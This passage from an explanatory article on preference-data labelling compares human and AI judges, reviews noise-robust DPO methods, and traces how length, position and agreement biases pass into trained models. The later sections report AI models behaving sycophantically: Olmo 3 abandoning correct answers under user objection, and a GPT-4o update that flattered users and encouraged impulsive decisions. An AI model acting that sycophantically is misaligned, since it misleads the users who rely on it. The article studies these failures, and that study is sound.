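Labels can also become more consistent because annotators with minority views have been removed. Suppose 80% of annotators like detailed answers, 20% like short ones, and the pairs they compare differ only in length. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time. Someone who likes detail agrees with 80% of their colleagues, while someone who likes brevity agrees with only 20%. A rule that removes annotators with low agreement will remove the second group, however careful its members are, and the rest will agree 100% of the time. The majority label stays the same, but the dataset no longer shows that some annotators preferred short answers.

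Guidelines can do the same thing before anyone labels a pair, by requiring the 20% to choose the detailed answer. Röttger and colleagues warn that writing down one standard risks ignoring minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in the process. They cite research finding that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If such annotators write the examples for a toxicity guideline, everyone who follows it may make the same mistake more consistently.

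Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may leave out minority views because annotators followed a guideline for each pair instead of giving their own preferences, though this made the labels more consistent. The researchers also prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs an annotator couldn't decide on.

### Why a product may still need one standard

A good reply to this objection is that a company moderating posts has to apply the same policy to everyone, and a user whose post it removes is entitled to ask which rule the post broke.

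Conflicting labels may also teach a model patterns that no annotator wanted. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn accidental patterns, such as text format, though they didn't study this closely. If one annotator chose the short answer and another the long one, and nothing in the data explains the difference, a model could plausibly learn whatever surface feature happens to predict the labels.

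This reply justifies choosing a standard, but it doesn't show that the chosen standard is a good one. A team can test that by asking a second group of people for their own opinions on a sample of its pairs, much as Röttger and colleagues did with their first group. If the second group consistently prefers the responses that the guidelines reject, the team needs to defend or change that part of the guidelines, even if its trained annotators agree perfectly.

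## How do human, AI and combined labels compare?

A fair comparison of human and AI labels gives people and AI judges the same pairs, or closely matched samples. Comparing models trained on datasets with different prompts and responses shows little about who labelled better. Liu and colleagues ran several fair tests of this kind while building the Skywork-Reward-V2 dataset. They had people and AI judges work together on about a million pairs before an automated stage filtered tens of millions.

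### A loop of people and AI judges

The researchers started with public preference pairs whose labels they didn't trust. People checked a small set, and AI judges labelled a larger one. The reward model trained on the AI labels, and the human-checked pairs served as its test. The team repeated this cycle eight times:

1. The reward model predicts the better response in each human-checked pair.
2. A search finds new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong prediction brings in up to eight new pairs. A correct one brings in up to three if the model was 69% confident, and one if it was 95% confident.
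3. A second search finds up to eight human-checked pairs similar to each new pair. Several AI judges see these examples, with their labels, before they judge the new pair.
4. Each judge answers more than once. The researchers combine the answers within each model, then across models, and add the result to the training data.

Suppose people chose the long Paris answer but the reward model prefers the short one. The first search might find other factual questions with one long and one short answer. The second would show the judges how people had judged similar cases.

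In the first cycle, Liu and colleagues compared ways of filtering the new pairs. When AI judges filtered them without human examples, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. It rose by 2.3 points when people did the filtering, and showing the AI judges similar human-checked pairs added another 0.9 points.

The annotators could use search engines and chatbots, so the 2.3 points aren't due to human judgement alone. In the team's guideline experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by just 0.4. With human guidance, the reward model reached 74.0 after one cycle, while a version without it took seven cycles to pass that score.

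The AI judges in the early cycles included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that weak judges may explain the poor AI-only result, and that they couldn't afford to run the strongest models at scale.

### Agreement with the checked labels

The researchers also labelled the human-checked pairs again in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones.

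| Who labelled the pairs again | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI judges and people | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges and people, with similar checked examples | 93% | 84% |

The original labels favour the combination, which is clearly ahead in the last row. They came from people who used AI tools under the same protocol. For many objective pairs, a language model had marked each response as correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. If the model misled the annotator, a person working without AI could be marked wrong for a correct judgement. The similar examples also came from the human-checked set, so they showed the judges how these annotators tended to decide.

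The comparison in the first two rows is fairer but still not neutral. People outscored AI judges by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. All four figures are probably higher than they would be on ordinary data, because annotators had discarded the pairs they couldn't decide on.

### Cost and speed

Fewer than 20 trained annotators together produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, about 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. According to Liu and colleagues, an AI label that uses human examples often costs between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a human one.

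Other teams may pay more for human labels, since some of the researchers labelled pairs themselves without pay. At $50 an hour, the median rate in advertisements for AI training work, $0.70 pays for 50 seconds of an annotator's time, and a pair that takes five minutes costs more than $4.

### Why AI judges agree with one another

Jin and colleagues had three PhD students and six AI judges label the same 300 pairs of Chinese responses for *TaP*.

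| Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two students | 77% to 80% |
| A student and an AI judge | 74% to 90% |
| Two AI judges | 90% to 96% |

Two of the three students agreed with every AI judge more often than with either of the other students. Jin and colleagues conclude that the AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. The judges may be good at picking the response most people would choose. Many of the pairs may also have been easy, since the responses came from models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters.

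But the judges could also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If their mistakes were independent, each would have to be right about 96% of the time to reach their average agreement of 93%.

The students' labels allow a rough test of whether the mistakes were independent. If both the judges' and the students' mistakes were independent, each student's rate of agreement with the judges would predict how often the students agree with one another. The predicted rate is 75%, and the actual rate was 78%. The students might have shared some preferences that the judges lacked, but the difference is small for 300 pairs. The students could also call a tie, which complicates the calculation.

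*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight AI judges on responses that contained advertising. Their majority vote predicted people's choices less well than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

### Are newer judges as good as people?

Most of the comparisons from 2026 cover specialised tasks, and some use ratings instead of preference pairs. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), almost as often as two people agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

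Many studies instead compare the judge with a majority vote, which makes it look better than it is. Suppose 80% of people prefer the long Paris answer. Two people will agree 68% of the time, but one person will agree with the majority of three others 74% of the time. An AI judge that behaved exactly like one more annotator would therefore seem six points better than a human annotator.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when people and AI judges were measured in the same way, judges that had often seemed to match or beat people fell behind them overall on all three benchmarks tested. We should therefore be careful with a figure from *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where an AI label matched the majority label of three people on 81.3% of 400 pairs about dementia care.

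Averaging people's ratings has a similar effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), the kappa between AI judges and the average of two experts' ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.72 across three aspects of emotional support. The kappa between the two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. According to the paper, these results should not be taken to mean that the AI judges outperformed the experts.

Ties make figures from different studies harder to compare. In *MindTailor* (2026), pairs of AI judges agreed 66% to 76% of the time when a tie counted as an answer, and 82% to 91% when the researchers left out items with ties. People also disagree about what counts as a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had people label 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and the other chose a response. This figure covers five annotators, after the researchers excluded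 a sixth who agreed less with the rest.

A newer model isn't always a better judge. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared four models' scores with the majority view of human annotators. GPT-5 had the lowest agreement on every criterion, below the much older Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completeness scores differed from the human majority on seven of 30 questions, and were stricter each time. Averaging repeated scores from the same model wouldn't remove an error that consistently goes in one direction, but a team that knows about it can correct for it.

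### Sending pairs to people or AI judges

A team that can't afford human labels for every pair can send some pairs to people and the rest to AI judges. In Liu and colleagues' agreement table, people match the checked label more often than AI judges do, by 6 percentage points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones, so using a person improves accuracy about twice as much on a subjective pair.

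Liu and colleagues instead had their annotators start with objective, uncontroversial pairs. Many of the other pairs had no clear winner, such as two responses that both asked for clarification of a vague question in slightly different words. Starting with objective pairs makes sense for building a set of reliable examples for AI judges to copy. Sending subjective pairs to people makes more sense for preventing as many wrong labels as possible, provided that one response in those pairs is meaningfully better than the other.

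The researchers also say that AI judges mathematics and code faster and more reliably than people do, because many annotators can't solve the problems themselves. The table doesn't confirm this, since AI judges alone did worse than people on objective pairs. But the table doesn't show mathematics and code separately, and the researchers' advice is about strong reasoning models with access to tools.

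Someone also has to decide which pairs are objective. People who checked 500 of the AI-written descriptions agreed with the objective or subjective label 87.4% of the time. At that rate, about one pair in eight would be sorted incorrectly.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Han and colleagues choose the pairs for labelling that would reveal the most about how the model should change. Comparing two near-copies of "Paris." would reveal almost nothing. Comparing the short answer with the long one would help to show how much detail people want, but even a thousand such comparisons wouldn't show which tone they prefer.

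The method builds on a limit they proved for how far a DPO-trained model can fall short of the best possible one, given enough labels:

shortfall ≤ (C / n) × trace(I Σ⁺)

- n is the number of labelled pairs, and C is a constant.
- Σ measures how well the chosen pairs cover the different ways in which the model could change. Σ⁺ is its inverse, which is large where coverage is poor.
- I measures how much each of those changes would affect the model's answers.
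- The trace adds everything up, so it is largest when the pairs miss changes that matter a lot.

Halving the trace lowers the limit as much as doubling the number of labels. The exact calculation requires knowing the best possible model in advance, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. They prove that this works well if the two models are close.

In simulations, the method's shortfall was smaller than those of two earlier selection methods, by 4% to 44% for Dope and 58% to 61% for ActiveDPO. Comparing the starting model's most likely responses worked poorly.

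The tests on language models were small. In one, GPT-2-large wrote eight continuations for each of 175 film review openings, and the method picked one pair per opening. The model trained on these pairs balanced positive sentiment against drift from the starting model better than one trained on arbitrary pairs. In another, the researchers used the method to select half of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's dataset and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on them. GPT-4.1 judged this model better than one trained on an arbitrary half. But an arbitrary half is a weak baseline, and those pairs already had labels, so the second test didn't involve generating a large pool of new responses.

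### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A small sample of human labels can also show how far AI labels differ from human ones in a consistent direction. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer response in 80% of 10,000 pairs. On another 1,000 pairs, labelled by both the judge and people, the judge chooses the longer response 82% of the time and people do so 70% of the time. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 80% gives an estimate that people would choose the longer response in 68% of the 10,000 pairs.

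This can remove the average bias even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge saves few human labels. If the judge and people disagree on 12% of pairs, always because the judge prefers the longer response, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,700 human labels. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 1,040 human labels, hardly more than the 1,000 the team already paid for.

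Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO:

corrected loss = AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss − human-label loss) on the small set

Each term is an average over pairs. If the two sets contain responses from different models, the method gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble the AI-labelled ones.

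They tested it on summaries, using a small AI judge deliberately biased towards longer ones. The judge's labels matched the trusted labels only 63% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

| Share of trusted labels | Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels | DPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
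| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

With trusted labels on every pair, the win rate was 81.6%. But the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human annotators and also judged the results. When a GPT model judged them instead, the correction's advantage with 5% trusted labels shrank from 2.4 points to 0.4. The main experiments also don't include a model trained on the trusted labels alone, so it's hard to tell how much the AI labels added.

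Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, did include that comparison, but for image generators. They used 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by an AI judge. Their version of the correction changes the label that the model trains on:

new label = AI label + weight × (human label − AI label)

A label of 1 means that the second image is better, and 0 means that the first is. If the person and the judge agree, the label stays the same. If the judge's label is 1 and the person's is 0, a weight of 2 makes the new label −1, which pushes the model away from the second image harder than an ordinary 0 would. The extra push makes up for similar mistakes in pairs that no person checked.

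| Training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PickScore |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 |
| The same, plus 3,750 AI labels | 21.71 |
| The same mixture, with the correction | 21.91 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 |

PickScore automatically estimates how much people would like an image. Adding uncorrected AI labels made the model slightly worse here, although it helped in the other three combinations of model and dataset. In a blind test, people preferred images from the corrected method to those from the uncorrected mixture 54.1% of the time, excluding ties. They slightly preferred images from the model trained on 5,000 human labels to those from the corrected method.

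Pham and colleagues also tried a much weaker AI judge, whose labels matched people's only half the time, no better than coin tosses. The corrected method did nearly as well with this judge as with their best one, which matched people 83% of the time. The AI labels may therefore have contributed little useful information about preferences.

### Dividing a $5,000 budget

In Liu and colleagues' example budget, a human-checked pair costs $0.50, an AI-labelled pair $0.05 and an automatically filtered pair $0.01. They suggest spending half of a $50,000 budget on 50,000 human-checked pairs, and the rest on 500,000 AI-labelled pairs and several million filtered ones. But the AI-labelled pairs alone would cost $25,000, which leaves no money for the filtered pairs.

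Suppose a team has $5,000 and the same prices for human and AI labels. Suppose also that three-quarters of its pairs are objective, about the same share as in Liu and colleagues' data, and that its labels are as accurate as their agreement table suggests. That table probably understates how accurate people are without AI tools.

If mistakes are random, a label is worth roughly (2 × accuracy − 1)² times as much as a perfect label. A coin toss is therefore worth nothing, and a label that is right 75% of the time is worth about a quarter of a perfect one.

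| Plan | Pairs | Accuracy | Worth in perfect labels, if mistakes are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label everything | 10,000 | 80% | 3,600 |
| AI judges label everything | 100,000 | 72% | 20,400 |
| People label subjective pairs, AI judges the rest | 30,800 | 75% | 7,800 |

On these assumptions, AI labels are by far the best value for money, because the team gets ten times as many, which outweighs their lower accuracy. This holds only if the mistakes are random. If the judges consistently favour long answers, another 50,000 labels will only strengthen that bias in the model. Liu and colleagues' AI-only filtering improved their reward model by just 0.1 points, so this kind of calculation may greatly overstate the value of AI labels.

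To find out, the team could spend $1,100 to have people and AI judges label the same 2,000 pairs, and the remaining $3,900 would buy another 78,000 AI labels. If the judges chose the longer answer 12 percentage points more often than people did, and the two disagreed on 20% of pairs, the team could measure that difference to within about 2 points. The human labels would take about a week at the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators.

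## What errors does each method pass on to the trained model?

Whether cheap AI labels are good value depends on whether the judges' mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes are as likely to favour one response as the other, while systematic mistakes keep favouring the same kind of response, such as the longer one.

With enough labels, a team can find the majority preference despite random misclicks, but extra labels don't correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose 55% of careful people would prefer short answers to a certain kind of question. If annotators misclick on a random 20% of pairs, the short answer still gets a majority of the labels, 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53%. If they never misclick but lean towards length, and this adds 15 points to the long answer's share, the long answer gets 60%. More labels then make the team more certain of the wrong conclusion, because it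 knows the 60% figure to within about 5 points with 100 labels and to within half a point with 10,000.

Random mistakes still make every preference look weaker than it is. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that with unlimited data, DPO learns a score gap of log[q / (1 − q)], where q is the share of labels that favour a response. Here the misclicks shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.12, and collecting more labels doesn't restore it.

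### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss to undo this shrinkage:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

- L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss for the stored label, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss if the label were reversed.
- ε is the chance that a label is flipped.

Take the model from the first Paris example, which has learned to favour the long answer. Its ordinary loss is 0.405 if the label favours the long answer and 1.099 if the label favours the short one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are:

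- Long answer chosen: (0.8 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 1.099) / 0.6 = 0.174
- Short answer chosen: (0.8 × 1.099 − 0.2 × 0.405) / 0.6 = 1.330

If the long answer is truly better, 80% of the labels will favour it, and the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.174 + 0.2 × 1.330 = 0.405, the same loss the model would have had with clean labels.

The formula divides by zero at ε = 0.5, where labels are wrong half the time and so carry no information about which response is preferred. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove grows with 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of pairs needed to keep it fixed grows with the square of that factor. Compared with error-free labels, this means 2.8 times as many pairs at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

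The correction assumes that the team knows ε and that every pair has the same chance of having its label flipped, whatever the responses say. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. The second assumption is harder to satisfy. *RE-PO* lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort feedback among the sources of label noise, and of these only low-effort feedback produces nearly random errors.

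### Testing noise-tolerant DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several methods. They used a reward model to compare the results with a model trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO, so a 50% win rate means the two models were rated equally good.

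| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Smoothed labels (cDPO) | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Corrected loss (rDPO) | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss repaired part of the damage, but smoothing made it worse because it adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, which further weakens preferences already weakened by the flips. Qu and colleagues found the same ranking with a larger model, on both summaries and dialogue. On their scale, where 1 is a draw with ordinary DPO and 2 is a win every time, the corrected loss scored between 1.22 and 1.41 and smoothing between 0.76 and 0.91.

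PLC-DPO and RW-DPO adjust each pair separately, according to how strongly the model being trained disagrees with the pair's label. RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues propose, keeps a pair at full weight if the model agrees with the label and lowers the weight if the model clearly disagrees. RW-DPO treats a weight below one half as evidence for the opposite label.

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO mostly failed to find the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO's corrections landed on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no deliberately flipped labels. This may be because the original labels, which came from an AI judge, already contained mistakes, or because the methods help for a reason unrelated to wrong labels.

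Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect flipped labels. Suppose flipped and correct labels are equally common, and someone knows the true scores of both responses. Luo and colleagues prove that this person's best guess about whether a label is flipped is still wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. For the Paris pair, which has a gap of 0.8, the probability is 31%.

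#### When the flips follow a pattern

Luo and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true preference exactly. The flips were random in some simulations and in others depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, much as a careless annotator's mistakes might depend on length. The table shows the error in the direction of the learned preference, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to a feature |
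|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.150 | 0.153 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.383 | 0.591 |
| Corrected loss | 0.383 | 0.592 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.566 |

The corrected loss reduced the overall error by strengthening the learned preferences, but their direction was as wrong as before. RW-DPO did slightly better. But it starts from an ordinary DPO model, and if the labels have already trained that model to prefer long answers, the labels RW-DPO treats as unreliable will mainly be those that favour short ones.

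The method that Qu and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. It rewords each prompt by translating it into Chinese and back, and learns to weight the pairs so that the model's preference between the two responses stays the same after the rewording. A model that always prefers the longer response would easily pass this check.

### How a small lean becomes a strong habit

Training can make a bias much larger than it was in the labels. The exact solution behind DPO multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward score and β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, and annotators choose the long one 60% of the time. The gap in r is then log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 58, and the model ends up writing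 long answers 98% of the time.

Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, but it moves the model in the same direction. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that a trait becomes more common whenever responses with it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than responses without it. If the starting model almost never shows the trait, there is little to amplify. In the example above, a model that began with one long answer in 10,000 would still write long answers less than 1% of the time after training.

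Shapira and colleagues find a similar effect when a developer samples many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A filter that picks chosen responses this way can therefore strengthen a reward model's bias before DPO starts.

### Length and formatting

Both people and AI judges can favour long responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer responses are chosen more often, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew in the data. The clearest measurement in people so far comes from the experiment with lawyers, where about two-thirds of the preference for better answers was associated with length.

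AI judges differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of them on pairs in which one response was a longer version of the other. On a scale where positive numbers mean a preference for the longer response, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the shorter response at −0.12.

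Some reward models now seem to penalise length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, did so 83.7% of the time when the correct answer was wordy, but only 49.5% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute did so 56.2% of the time when the correct answer was wordy and 81.2% when it was concise. Correcting for length bias raised the second model's result for wordy answers to 75.5% and left its result for concise ones almost unchanged.

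The direction of length bias also depends on the dataset. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared responses on 87 attributes across 17 public data sources. Wordier responses tended to win in Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K. Mixing sources could therefore cancel a length bias or make it worse, depending on the proportions.

DPO can also exaggerate formatting, as it did in the delta learning test with bold headings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than most others, since a program can count words and headings.

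### The order of the responses

People and AI judges can also favour a response because of its position. In the 2024 HelpSteer2 data, the second response won about five percentage points more often than the first. Cao and colleagues tested 21 AI judges with the responses in both orders and excluded two from their main analysis for severe position bias.

The DPO loss doesn't include the position of each response, so a model can't directly learn a judge's bias toward the left-hand one. Suppose a judge picks the left-hand response on 20% of pairs without reading and is right about the rest. If the order is shuffled, half of those careless picks are wrong, so 10% of the labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.1). But if one model's responses always appear on the left, the same judge gives that model extra wins, and training rewards its style.

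### An AI judge's preference for text like its own

If some of the responses come from an AI judge's own model family, the judge will pick them too often, and the trained model will pick up their style. Only AI judges can have this bias, but annotators who copy a chatbot's verdict can bring it into human data.

Recent evidence suggests that the bias is far from universal. In *Judging the Judges*, AI judges compared 50 pairs of responses from Gemini and Claude models and did not consistently favour their own model family.

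AI judges may favour responses from related models partly because they prioritise the same attributes. When two judges in *JudgeProfile* chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of an attribute, such as specificity. They seemed to differ mainly in how much weight they gave each attribute. A judge that gives more weight to detail will favour any model that writes detailed answers, including related models.

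Cao and colleagues used this finding to adjust the judges. They kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 attributes and used reference labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute. Average agreement with new reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The method copies whatever standard the reference labels contain, so labels that favour long responses would produce a judge that favours them too.

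### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user even at the expense of the truth. Research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Lambert points out that teams often don't think to cover such biases in the criteria they give annotators. The evidence on AI judges is more mixed, as the Olmo 3 data shows.

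*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of Olmo 3. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected without naming an alternative. The researchers tried 11 such objections, including "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again.", and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

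| Training of the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on AI-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on size-based pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on size-based pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Imitating the chosen responses, without DPO | 21.3% |

The rate more than doubled after DPO and was still 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Size-based pairs, which are labelled by which model wrote each response, raised the rate far more than AI-judged pairs did. Reversing the labels on the size-based pairs almost eliminated the behaviour, but it isn't a practical remedy because it also lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 57.7% to 39.3%.

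The result also held for Tülu 3. DPO on the model's original AI-judged pairs lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%, but using size-based pairs for the same prompts raised it to 27.0%.

#### How neutral pairs can teach a model to give in

The researchers found no sign that the chosen responses were more agreeable, which would have been the obvious explanation. If anything, the labels discouraged sycophancy. Only 4% of the dataset consisted of longer conversations. The user corrected a fact in just 11 of these, and the model never gave in wrongly. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stated or implied view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a false claim by the user, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

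Blank and colleagues look to the response models instead. When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the score that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log [p_large(y) / p_small(y)]

A response scores highly if the large model is likely to write it and the small model is not. This rewards quality, but also the large model's other tendencies. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gave in to 13.6% of user objections, while Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave in to 0.6%. A model that learns to be more like Qwen3-32B and less like Qwen3-0.6B may also learn to give in, even if no pair includes a user objection.

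This would also explain how the trained model reached 38.1%, nearly three times the rate of the model it was learning from. DPO rewards the difference between the two models and doesn't set a limit on it. On the same data, six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO, while imitating the chosen responses raised it less than half as much.

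To test the idea, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on responses from 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

Larger models are often more sycophantic, so size itself could be responsible. Two of the pairs help to separate these explanations, and they point in different directions:

- **OLMo 2:** The 7-billion-parameter model gave in more often than the 32-billion-parameter one. Preferring the smaller model's responses raised the trained model's rate to 17.9%, while preferring the larger model's left it at 11.9%. This supports the explanation based on the models' own sycophancy.
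- **Qwen3:** The 14-billion-parameter model gave in slightly less often than the 4-billion-parameter one. Preferring its responses should have lowered the trained model's rate a little, but the rate rose to 24.5%.

The response models' sycophancy therefore seems to be an important cause, but something else that comes with size or ability probably contributes.

#### Looking for the harmful pairs

To filter the problem out, the researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after DPO as it answered the test questions, and looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same way. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs had little effect.

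Another method selected the 25,000 size-based pairs that seemed most likely to teach yielding to social pressure. Models trained on these pairs were at most 3 points more sycophantic than models trained on 25,000 random ones.

The results from random subsets explain why filtering failed. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 size-based pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a team could discard most of the dataset and still get the full effect.

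Blank and colleagues suggest using response models with similar levels of sycophancy, and say the realistic way to do this is to have an AI judge choose from a large pool of models. They did not test matched models separately as a remedy. The lower rates with AI-judged pairs are encouraging, but the Allen Institute got its best benchmark results by combining AI-judged and size-based pairs, so dropping the size-based ones could make the model less capable.

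The test also covers only one kind of sycophancy. When the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. On those questions, training on size-based pairs made Tülu 3 *less* sycophantic, lowering its rate from 71.4% to 59.7%. Olmo 3 already gave in to users before DPO, but DPO made it do so under much weaker pressure.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

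On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

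Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI doesn't specify in either account how much of the change came from the thumbs data, so the case doesn't prove that user ratings alone make a model sycophantic.

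Users were rating answers to their own questions here, so the suspected bias was in the feedback itself. The labels in the Olmo 3 data showed no such preference, and the problem came from how the developers had built the pairs.

OpenAI's tests missed the new model's sycophancy partly because the company judged the model by the same kind of feedback that had helped train it. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt "slightly" off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and added sycophancy tests to its release process.

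### Which errors could a guideline or filter have caught?

| Error | Who shows it | What could catch or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | People and AI judges | Repeated labels, or the corrected loss |
| Favouring length or formatting | People and AI judges, in either direction | A guideline on length, or a filter that limits the difference |
| Favouring a position | People and AI judges | Shuffling, or judging each pair in both orders |
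| Favouring familiar text | Some AI judges | Human labels on a sample, or a judge from another model family |
| Rewarding agreement | People, with mixed evidence for AI judges | A rule to check the user's claim before judging the response |
| Copying habits of the response models | Nobody, since the labels can all be correct | Tests of the response models and the trained model |

Users who click a thumbs-up button don't follow annotation guidelines, so a rule about checking the user's claims might have helped only if OpenAI had paid annotators instead. OpenAI already had a written standard that discouraged sycophancy, and it could have asked annotators to apply it to a sample of the thumbs data. Comparing their verdicts with the users' ratings might have revealed the bias towards agreement.

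No annotation guideline could have helped Olmo 3, because the labels weren't at fault, and the filters that Blank and colleagues tried didn't work. Testing the two Qwen models would have revealed the gap between 13.6% and 0.6% before anyone generated a pair. But the 14- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, whose responses nearly doubled the rate, would have passed the same test. The more reliable check is to train a model on a sample of the pairs, object to its correct answers, and count how often it changes them.
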